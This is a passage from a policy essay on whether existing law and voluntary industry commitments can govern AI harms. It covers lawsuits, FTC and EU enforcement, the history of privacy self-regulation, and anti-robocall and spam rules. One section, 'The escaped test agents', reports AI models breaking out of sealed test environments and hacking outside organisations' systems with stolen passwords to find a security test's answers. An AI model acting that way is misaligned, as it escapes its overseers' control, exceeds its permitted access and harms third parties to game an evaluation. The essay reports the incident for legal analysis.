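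Enforcement is weaker than the rulings suggest. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal job discrimination agency to stop using the disparate impact theory. Applicants can still sue under the same statutes, but they have to rely on private lawyers. In January 2026 Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could handle a class action, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". The privilege ruling also means his lawyers can't see the company's own bias tests, which may be the most useful evidence.

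In the second lawsuit, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her claims all came from older law, including product liability, negligence and Florida's ban on deceptive trade practices. The company replied that "neither the First Amendment nor state tort law" permits the liability she sought, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. According to Quimbee, it argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech or, alternatively, that the app was a service and so fell outside product liability law. Section 230 covers what users post, so it is an awkward fit for words that a company's own system generates.

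In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead, including claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the chatbot. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", though the Free Speech Center notes that she limited this to the current stage of the case. She also found that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. A Character.AI spokesperson told Courthouse News that "the law takes time to adapt to new technology", which comes close to contradicting the claim that existing law is enough.

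Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this case along with other families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so no higher court will decide its speech question. The settlement may have been good for the families, but the next family to sue will have to rely on one trial judge's provisional opinion.

### Can a company hold both positions?

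A charge of hypocrisy is weak against any one company, because Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that existing law covered the harms, while Workday and Character Technologies made the arguments in court. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Character, but investors don't write a company's legal briefs.

Even a single company could fairly say both things, since defendants are entitled to every defence the law gives them and the First Amendment is existing law too. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that courts have blocked similar suits against other media for decades and that Conway's analysis was cursory. A vendor can also believe discrimination law is adequate because it holds the employer responsible. Someone who says existing law is enough may mean that it strikes the right balance, even when the injured person gets nothing.

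A legislator who is told that existing law already covers biased hiring software will probably assume that a rejected applicant can sue the company that made it. If vendors were exempt, Derek Mobley, who sued the software vendor Workday, would have to sue each employer separately, and each employer would know only its own results. Legislators could ask industry witnesses at hearings whether their companies would accept in court that the law applies to them. A yes would strengthen a company's case against a new rule, while a refusal to answer would suggest a possible gap in existing law.

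### The escaped test agents

The hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are a harder test of this claim, because no person ordered them. Two OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and used stolen passwords and unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers, looking for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. Andreessen Horowitz was right that cyberattacks are illegal, but it is unclear who, if anyone, committed this crime.

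The FTC moved fairly quickly under its existing powers, without needing a new AI law. It opened an investigation in the summer and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed with the agency. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make executives testify. It had already approved a ten-year resolution to make such demands easier to issue in AI cases.

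This supports the argument on one point, that the FTC has the power to investigate. It is less clear that the FTC can show a violation, because the agency is looking for harm to consumers and the victims of the hacks were organisations. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency may argue that the companies misled customers about how safe their products were. If the FTC proved that, the usual result of a first violation would be an order like the one Facebook received in 2012. The process may also be slow. An earlier FTC investigation of OpenAI that began in 2023 was still open in September 2025, according to Claims Journal (2025).

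The EU's AI Act was written for models like these, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies. The act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model goes on the market or into service, and its security and incident-reporting duties apply to models already on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the hack probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

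Others read the act more broadly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that the act can apply once a company starts using a system internally. The facts may matter as much as the wording, because Faegre Drinker describes only one of OpenAI's two models as unreleased, and the exemption is a weaker defence for a model that was already on sale.

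The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has acted while lawyers still disagree. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal cases could open that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that uses these powers had only 36 people to police the world's most advanced AI developers when the powers took effect in August, according to The Next Web.

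This possible gap comes from the research exemption, which makes sense if experiments stay in the laboratory and the danger begins when a product goes on sale. But developers now run their most demanding tests before release, with models that can break out of the test. Küsters points out that aviation dealt with the same problem by giving accident investigators authority over test flights as well as certified ones.

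The gap also weakens the argument for new laws, since a statute about AI may not cover the next harm. The AI Act is two years old and California's SB 53 is newer, yet the state said the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

### When a new rule only duplicates an old one

The best argument for relying on existing law is that if a harm already meets all four conditions, a second rule on the same conduct prevents very little, but companies still have to pay to document that they follow both, which is hardest on small firms. ITIF wants lawmakers to identify specific harms that the market cannot handle before considering rules. New laws can also take longer to protect people than existing ones. Mobley's lawsuit has been moving forward since 2023 under decades-old statutes, while Colorado's 2024 law never protected any applicants.

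This argument fits harms that a person or company causes on purpose, or that a business causes while doing something the law already regulates. It works for false claims about what an AI product can do, and for scams if the police can find the scammer. CSIS cites Credit Karma, a personal finance company that had to pay $3 million after the FTC accused it of misrepresenting customers' chances of approval for credit. The agency used the company's own experiments on its users as evidence. The argument also works when a bank uses a biased model to refuse loans, because the bank makes the decision and lending law already applies to it. A separate AI statute on any of these harms would mostly repeat existing duties.

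The argument is weaker where the injured person can't tell what happened. A rejected applicant seldom learns that software made the decision, let alone how, so a duty to disclose its use adds a protection that discrimination law lacks. The argument is also weak where courts haven't settled whether anyone owes a duty, as with children's use of chatbots.

Existing law is least suited to very large accidents, because fines and damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $1 billion runs a small risk of causing $50 billion of damage, its owners stand to lose $1 billion at most, so they will spend too little on prevention. SB 1047 was aimed at this kind of harm, and making large cyberattacks illegal does not change the owners' incentives.

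Existing law also does little to bring accidents to light. Küsters notes that everything the public knows about the Hugging Face hack depended on two companies' willingness to disclose it. Fraud laws punish a company for lying about such an incident, but they don't generally require it to tell anyone. A reporting duty therefore duplicates little existing law, provided its threshold is low enough to cover an incident like that one.

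## The claim that it is too early and that industry can regulate itself

Lawmakers who accept that existing law leaves gaps often hear that it is too early to fill them. Opponents of early rules argue that regulators know too little about AI to write good ones, so governments should wait for evidence of harm. They add that companies' voluntary commitments will protect the public in the meantime.

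The argument for waiting depends partly on the claim that companies will keep their commitments. Waiting does little damage if companies prevent most harm on their own or governments can repair it once it appears. Otherwise, waiting can do more damage than a poorly designed rule.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, people can change a technology early on but don't yet know what its bad effects will be. Later they know the effects, but so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol.

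Both sides can quote the dilemma, because its first half supports waiting and its second half supports acting early. Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless, and advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also suggested keeping several technologies available and relying on many small units instead of a few huge ones. Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

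Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and that in 1908 nobody could have known how much to spend on it, for the same reason that nobody could foresee the pollution. He also thought the dilemma was too stark, because knowledge comes in degrees. An engineer in 1990 couldn't foresee everything about electric cars, but could foresee far more than a car maker could in 1908.

AI is in a similar middle position. SB 1047 covered cyberattacks in 2024, two years before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Its drafters had roughly the right kind of harm in mind, though the bill described far greater damage. Collingridge's advice also applies differently to different decisions. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, because anyone may have kept a copy.

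### The case for restraint

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for waiting. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that new technologies, from the printing press to comic books, have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then bad laws. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says lawmakers can't avoid this by studying harder, because much of what they need to know is scattered among millions of people, and some of it doesn't exist until those people have to make a choice. He adds that rules based on guesses become hard to update, and that large companies shape them to suit themselves. He wants courts to apply general law to actual disputes, and innovation to go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm.

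His main example is alcohol. Scientists have been interested in whether moderate drinking is healthy for at least a century and still disagree, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI now. But governments didn't need to settle that question to ban drunk driving or sales to children. Lawmakers can likewise act on the AI harms they understand without legislating on the rest.

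The history is also selective if it includes only the fears that now seem unfounded. A fair account would include asbestos and leaded petrol, where early warnings were right and governments acted decades late.

Dickinson's worry that rules become hard to change has some support in older fields, such as copyright, but it fits the first AI laws less well. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, and the EU amended its AI Act within two years. These cases show only that lawmakers can loosen a rule quickly when industry objects, and tightening one may be much harder.

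### When a demand for evidence causes delay

Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof can stop governments from ever getting that proof. They point out that opponents of rules on tobacco, acid rain and climate change also said the science was too uncertain to justify action. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess the sources, which are a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

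The resemblance doesn't make the critics of SB 1047 wrong, since people who ask for evidence may actually want it. Casper and colleagues attack a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy over the undisclosed industry ties of five of its 17 authors. But the article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, later helped produce one of the most detailed checks on whether AI companies keep their promises.

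Their better argument is that companies hold the evidence and have little reason to publish it, so outsiders who wait for it may wait indefinitely. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a requirement for nutrition labels is the second. They accept that uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt duties such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents, because these produce the missing information.

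This answers Dickinson even on his own premises, since courts and legislatures can't respond to harm they never hear about. But Casper and colleagues underestimate the cost of paperwork when they call the downside of such rules "practically negligible". Much of the GDPR imposes procedural duties, yet it reduced investment in start-ups. Their claim is more plausible for a law like SB 53, which mainly binds the largest developers.

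### The internet in 1996 and 1997

The early internet is the best example for people who favour waiting. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, it declared a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, said that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. American companies went on to dominate the industry. Dickinson quotes Maureen Ohlhausen, a former FTC commissioner, who credited the internet's benefits to "entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment".

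The growth shows that online business could flourish without detailed rules in advance, but not that light regulation caused the growth, because we can't observe how the United States would have done under stricter rules. Internet use was already rising fast before 1996. By 2000 a larger share of people were online in Sweden and Norway than in America, even though both countries had passed data protection laws in the 1970s. Europe produced few large internet companies, but Anu Bradford's explanations for that, such as fragmented markets and scarce capital, also apply to the 1990s.

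The American policy also included government intervention. Section 230 gave websites protection that offline publishers lacked, and Dickinson himself uses it as an example of technology-specific law. If it helped the internet grow, that counts against his advice to rely on general law and the courts. Dial-up access needed modems, so it also depended on an earlier intervention, the FCC's Carterfone decision.

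Online commerce thrived under light rules, as predicted, but there is no way to test whether light rules were the reason. Growth is also a poor measure of what happened to users. On privacy, the government did check whether industry kept its promises.

### Privacy promises, 1998 to 2000

The 1997 framework called for industry to protect privacy through its own codes and said that pressure for government action would grow if industry failed to do so. The following year, the FTC surveyed about 1,400 websites for a report to Congress. More than 85% collected personal information, but only 14% of the commercial sites in its main sample told visitors anything about what they did with it.

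Websites had little reason to do better on privacy. Few visitors chose a site for its privacy policy, and because the FTC could enforce published promises, the legally safest choice was to make none.

In 1998 the FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy online, which Congress passed that October, and gave industry more time on everything else. By 1999 about two-thirds of the busy sites in a survey led by a Georgetown University professor posted some information about privacy. Only about 10% covered all four practices the FTC wanted: telling people what a site collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure. In July 1999 the FTC accepted industry's promises of further progress and told Congress that a general law was not yet appropriate.

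Privacy notices spread faster than privacy protections because companies had more incentive to post them. They wanted to head off a law, and IBM, then one of the biggest online advertisers, had said it would stop advertising on sites without privacy policies. A site could satisfy IBM by posting a page of text, whereas letting people see their data cost money and letting them refuse its use reduced what advertisers would pay.

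In May 2000 the FTC reported a new survey, which found that some 88% of the sites in its random sample now posted something about privacy, but only 20% followed all four practices even in part. Among the most popular sites, 42% did. Industry had set up seal programmes, which let a website display a badge if it met certain standards, but only 8% of the sampled sites had joined one. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law.

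Congress didn't pass a new statute, and in October 2001 the new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws. After that, a company could ignore the four practices without risking a new statute, and if it had promised nothing, it didn't risk an FTC case either.

The share of sites posting notices rose roughly sixfold in two years without a general statute (the comparison is approximate because the surveys sampled different sites). But industry had predicted that its own efforts would make a law unnecessary. That prediction failed, since four in five sites still fell short by the FTC's measure.

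### Do Not Track

A decade later, industry made a more specific promise. Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent a short signal with every page request, telling the website and its advertising partners that the user did not want to be tracked from site to site. The signal did not block tracking, so it worked only if the companies that received it chose to obey.

In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main advertising trade groups, pledged at a White House event that its members would honour the signal. The Obama administration was then proposing a privacy law, and the FTC had endorsed the idea of Do Not Track. This gave companies a reason to make the promise, but they had much less reason to keep it once the proposed law stalled.

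The promise was also vague. Privacy groups thought "do not track" meant companies should stop collecting the data, while advertisers thought companies could still collect some of it for other purposes as long as they didn't use it to target adverts. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had formed a group in 2011 to settle such questions. The group worked by consensus, so the companies with the most to lose could hold out for a weak definition or leave.

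Microsoft then announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. If obeying the signal halved what an advertising company earned from a user, the company would lose 5% of its revenue if 10% of users sent it, and 25% if half of them did. The alliance said its members did not have to honour the signal if the browser maker, rather than the user, had switched it on. That was a reasonable point about consent, but it also removed the most expensive part of the pledge.

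The alliance left the standards group in September 2013. Yahoo, which had been honouring the signal, stopped in 2014. Companies that honoured it lost money to rivals that didn't, and users couldn't reward them because they couldn't tell which companies were doing so. The consortium closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard or planned to, so the forecast that industry would honour the signal proved wrong.

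California later gave legal force to a technically similar signal, Global Privacy Control. Businesses covered by the state's privacy act must treat it as a request not to sell the user's data. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about ignoring the signal.

Voluntary rules can work when somebody has the power to enforce them. An article in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, recommends that the AI industry regulate itself through a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join an organisation like it, and it can fine or expel them. The article also quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies regulate themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". If he is right, self-regulation weakens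 when the threat of a law recedes, as it did in 2001.

### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether they did.

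Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its description of the companies' scores.

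These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, except on public reporting, and may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Other scores are too high. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made no such products got full marks. The average among the eight companies that made them was 83.9%.

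The study also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The prediction that voluntary commitments would protect the public in the meantime was therefore at best partly correct. Some companies published a good deal of what they had promised to do, but outsiders had no way to tell whether others had kept their promises.

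### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made more precise promises, which 20 companies eventually signed. Each would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would respond. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

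The other 12 had published frameworks, and the pledge probably helped. The signatories had agreed to publish by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and over half of the frameworks appeared that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But the content was weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

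Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods, so low marks on that scale are unsurprising. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. A company that combined the best practices from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall if all the companies relaxed together.

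Like the White House study, this one assessed documents. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. At that time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews.

SB 53 turned part of this voluntary system into law by fining large developers that break their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies the same incentive to promise little that websites had in 1998. A developer that says it "may consider" pausing at a defined level of risk is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause. Making developers keep their promises will do little unless the law also sets some minimum for what they promise.

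### The delay to the AI Act

The EU delayed part of its AI law after the law was already in place. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. The final version of the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

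The best justification was that the technical standards weren't ready. The act sets general requirements, and a company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Without standards, a small firm would have had to interpret the law itself or pay lawyers to do so. Similar uncertainty seems to have driven investors away from new European firms in 2018.

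The other justification was competitiveness. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the Commission's aim of cutting regulatory burdens on business and cites Mario Draghi's report. This is a much weaker reason for a delay, because a burden that is too heavy in 2026 will still be too heavy in 2027. Raposo (2026), who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, makes this criticism in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, writing that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

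The missing standards don't show that regulators knew too little to act, because companies' own experts help to write the standards, and an industry that wants a delay has little reason to hurry. This doesn't prove that anyone stalled, since two years was a short time to write standards on a subject with few existing ones to copy. The EU kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models on schedule, and the amendment that postponed other rules also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

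The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the readiness of the standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The fixed dates make the case for the delay easy to check. If missing standards were the real obstacle, companies should be able to comply by December 2027, provided the standards arrive in time. If companies still ask for another postponement once the standards are ready, something else was the obstacle.

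## The claim that bad actors will ignore the rules

Pledges and compliance deadlines affect only companies that are willing to follow rules. Opponents of AI laws point out that the most dangerous people aren't willing. A column in the trade magazine Intelligent Tech Channels warned that onerous restrictions on AI would "only result in bad actors having the advantage". The argument has three steps:

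1. Some people cause the harm on purpose, and they will ignore the rule.
2. The harm therefore continues.
3. Law-abiding companies still pay to comply.

Supporters of regulation often accept that criminals won't comply. A writer in Tech Policy Press who wants strict rules for open-weight models concedes that licence terms are "meaningless" against hostile states, militaries and scammers, who already operate outside the law. Burglars also ignore the law, but people don't treat that as a reason to repeal laws against burglary.

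The argument that harm will continue because criminals won't comply rests on three assumptions that are often left unstated: deliberate wrongdoers cause most of the harm, they don't depend on suppliers who obey the law, and stopping only part of the harm is worth little.

Suppose law-abiding firms cause 60% of a harm and criminals cause 40%. If every firm obeys a new rule against it, the harm falls by 60% even though no criminal obeys. If criminals then take over a quarter of what the firms gave up, the harm falls by only 45%. If they take over none of it, and half of their own activity depends on a law-abiding supplier they can't replace, a rule on suppliers brings the total fall to 80%.

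American rules on unwanted calls and emails are a good test, because they had to deal with both lawful marketers and criminals.

### The Do Not Call list

In June 2003 the FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of phone numbers that most telemarketers may not call. People added more than 10 million numbers in the first four days.

The FTC had predicted in court that the list would stop 80% of these calls. In an early survey, 87% of people who had signed up said they got fewer calls, and on average they reported a fall of 80%, according to the FTC. People on the list received 6 calls a month, 73% fewer than the 22 received by everyone else. In *Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry*, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office call the 80% figure questionable, partly because people had to remember how many calls they had received at least three months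 earlier. The 73% figure probably relies less on distant memories. It may understate the effect if people who signed up were getting more calls than others before they joined.

The list worked because much of the telemarketing of 2003 came from companies with addresses and reputations, and the FTC found that most of them complied. The direct cost to them has been small. In the 2025 fiscal year 1,834 organisations paid $17.7 million for access to the list, or about $9,650 each, and another 7,182 that needed only a few area codes paid nothing. (These figures leave out staff time and lost sales.)

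Then calling became cheap. Internet calling lets someone anywhere in the world place huge numbers of calls for very little money. Automatic diallers play a recording to whoever answers, and callers can fake the number that the recipient sees, a trick called spoofing. The FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025) gives these monthly averages for complaints about illegal robocalls, as such recorded calls are known:

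| Period | Complaints a month |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2009 | about 63,000 |
| Fiscal year 2017 | more than 375,000 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | about 92,000 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | about 133,000 |

Complaints are a rough measure of calls. They rose 45% between the last two years in the table, while YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that robocalls in the first ten months of 2025 were up less than 2%. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, also counts lawful robocalls such as school closure notices, so its totals don't isolate illegal calls either.

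Suing robocallers achieved little. Over 22 years the FTC sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over billions of calls and collected nearly $400 million. The FCC also fines robocallers but has to ask the Justice Department to collect unpaid fines. It referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

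As predicted, criminals ignored the do-not-call list. But the list was still useful, contrary to predictions, because it stopped a large share of lawful calls. Without it, people would presumably still be getting those calls on top of the illegal ones.

### Spam and the list that the FTC refused to build

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. It lets companies send marketing emails without asking first, but bans false sender details and misleading subject lines and requires a working way to opt out.

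NBC News' *Do-not-spam list won't work, FTC says* cites a study that found that by spring 2004, spam made up two-thirds of all email and 83% of email in the United States. eWeek reported that June that experts widely agreed there was more spam than before the law. Six months was a short trial, and with no comparison group, nobody can tell whether spam would have grown faster without the law. But the security company Kaspersky still classed about 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024.

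Most people see little spam because email providers filter it out. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Filters work without spammers' cooperation, whereas an unsubscribe link works only if the sender honours it. As predicted, spammers ignored the law and spam continued.

CAN-SPAM also required the FTC to plan a do-not-email registry, modelled on the popular do-not-call list. In June 2004 the FTC voted 5–0 to advise against creating one. It had consulted more than 80 people, hired three computer scientists and demanded information from seven internet providers with over half the consumer email market. It considered a list of addresses, a list of domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) and a service that would forward all marketing email, and concluded that it could not enforce any of them. It expected spammers to use a list of addresses as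 a directory of working accounts, turning it into a "National Do Spam List".

Here a regulator made the bad-actor argument and added that the rule would backfire. That prediction can't be tested because the registry never existed, but the reasoning was sound. A list of phone numbers hardly helps a scammer whose machine can dial every possible number. Working email addresses are harder to guess, so a verified list would be valuable. In 2003 a phone call also cost money and left billing records, while an email was almost free and its sender could hide. Internet calling later made phone calls much more like email.

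The FTC instead recommended email authentication, which lets the receiving system check that a message comes from the domain it names. The agency expected this to help providers filter spam and help the police find spammers. Email providers gradually adopted authentication, and in February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring it from anyone who sends large volumes of mail to their users.

### Putting the duty on phone companies

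Congress took a similar approach to phone calls in the TRACED Act of December 2019. Under the act, the FCC ordered phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which works like this:

1. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature and a grade. The top grade means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. The middle grade means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number. The lowest covers unverified calls, such as those from foreign networks.
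2. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.
3. It uses the grade, along with other information, to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

Large companies had to comply by June 2021 and nearly all others by the end of 2023. The requirement applies to these companies and gives scammers no new duty to ignore.

The Congressional Research Service credits the system with cutting spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls by about 11% from 2021 to 2022, but says its effect on the total number of robocalls is hard to pinpoint. There was no comparison group, so other causes could account for part of the drop. Some scammers may have switched to text messages, which the system does not cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, though texting was also growing for other reasons.

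The effect was modest partly because older network equipment can't carry the signature. In the first half of 2025, the largest American carriers signed and verified 84% of the calls between them, according to TNS (2025), a company that sells services to phone networks. Smaller carriers lag well behind, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts overall coverage at 54.8%.

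Another reason is that some phone companies vouch for bad calls by signing them. An industry group traces suspected illegal calls back to their source, and TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the company where the call started had signed 65% of these calls. On average, 30 or more phone companies appeared in the group's traces for the first time each month. A scammer who loses one careless phone company can find another or set one up. The FCC (2025) described the problem similarly when it tightened its rules on access to phone numbers that December.

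A signature still helps after the call, because it identifies the company that vouched for the call. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,300 companies from its database of approved providers, so other phone companies must refuse their calls. By YouMail's count, robocalls fell from about 5 billion in April 2025 to 3.8 billion in October. The fall began before the August removals, so they can't explain all of it. In April 2026 the count was 4.2 billion, about 16% lower than a year earlier.

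Regulators also have a better chance of collecting money from phone companies than from callers. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and he told the Associated Press that he wouldn't pay.

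The prediction by supporters of the TRACED Act that it would curb robocalls held in part. The effect was real but limited.

### What wrongdoers can't do without

These cases suggest that a rule works better when it binds a supplier that wrongdoers need than when it binds the wrongdoers themselves. Lawyers and economists call such a supplier a chokepoint. Google alone runs the filters that a spammer must get past to reach Gmail users. A robocaller also needs a phone company, but there are thousands, and some make money from the calls.

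The law also has to reach the supplier. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed an FTC case against an internet calling provider because Section 230 shielded it from liability. A supplier that faces penalties for its customers' conduct may turn away lawful customers, as some websites did after Congress made them liable for sex-trafficking content in 2018.

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can enforce rules by watching for misuse and closing accounts. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can cut off the people who have downloaded it. The bad-actor argument is therefore much stronger against rules on how people use open-weight models than against rules on how they use hosted ones.

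### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT shows how quickly ordinary users can get round a block. The data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models. OpenAI then cut off access from Italy.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, about half the usual rate of 2.4%. Over the next three working days there was no clear difference between the countries.

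Meanwhile, Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale of relative interest on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by 9% to 10% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost time setting up a workaround and then carried on as before.

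That explanation is plausible, but the fall in output is less certain than it sounds. It appeared in only one of four measures of activity, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no fall. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard all remained available, so the recovery may also have come partly from switching tools. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that the ban cut Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%. It also found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended, which suggests that many of them were about ChatGPT.

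The ban could serve its purpose despite the evasion, because the authority was trying to change OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI restored access at the end of April after publishing more about its use of personal data, giving Europeans a way to object and adding an age check for Italian users. A ban meant to keep a dangerous tool away from determined people would have failed because of the same evasion.

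### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude, usually without that person's knowledge. The operators already ignore their victims' rights, and many hide their own identities.

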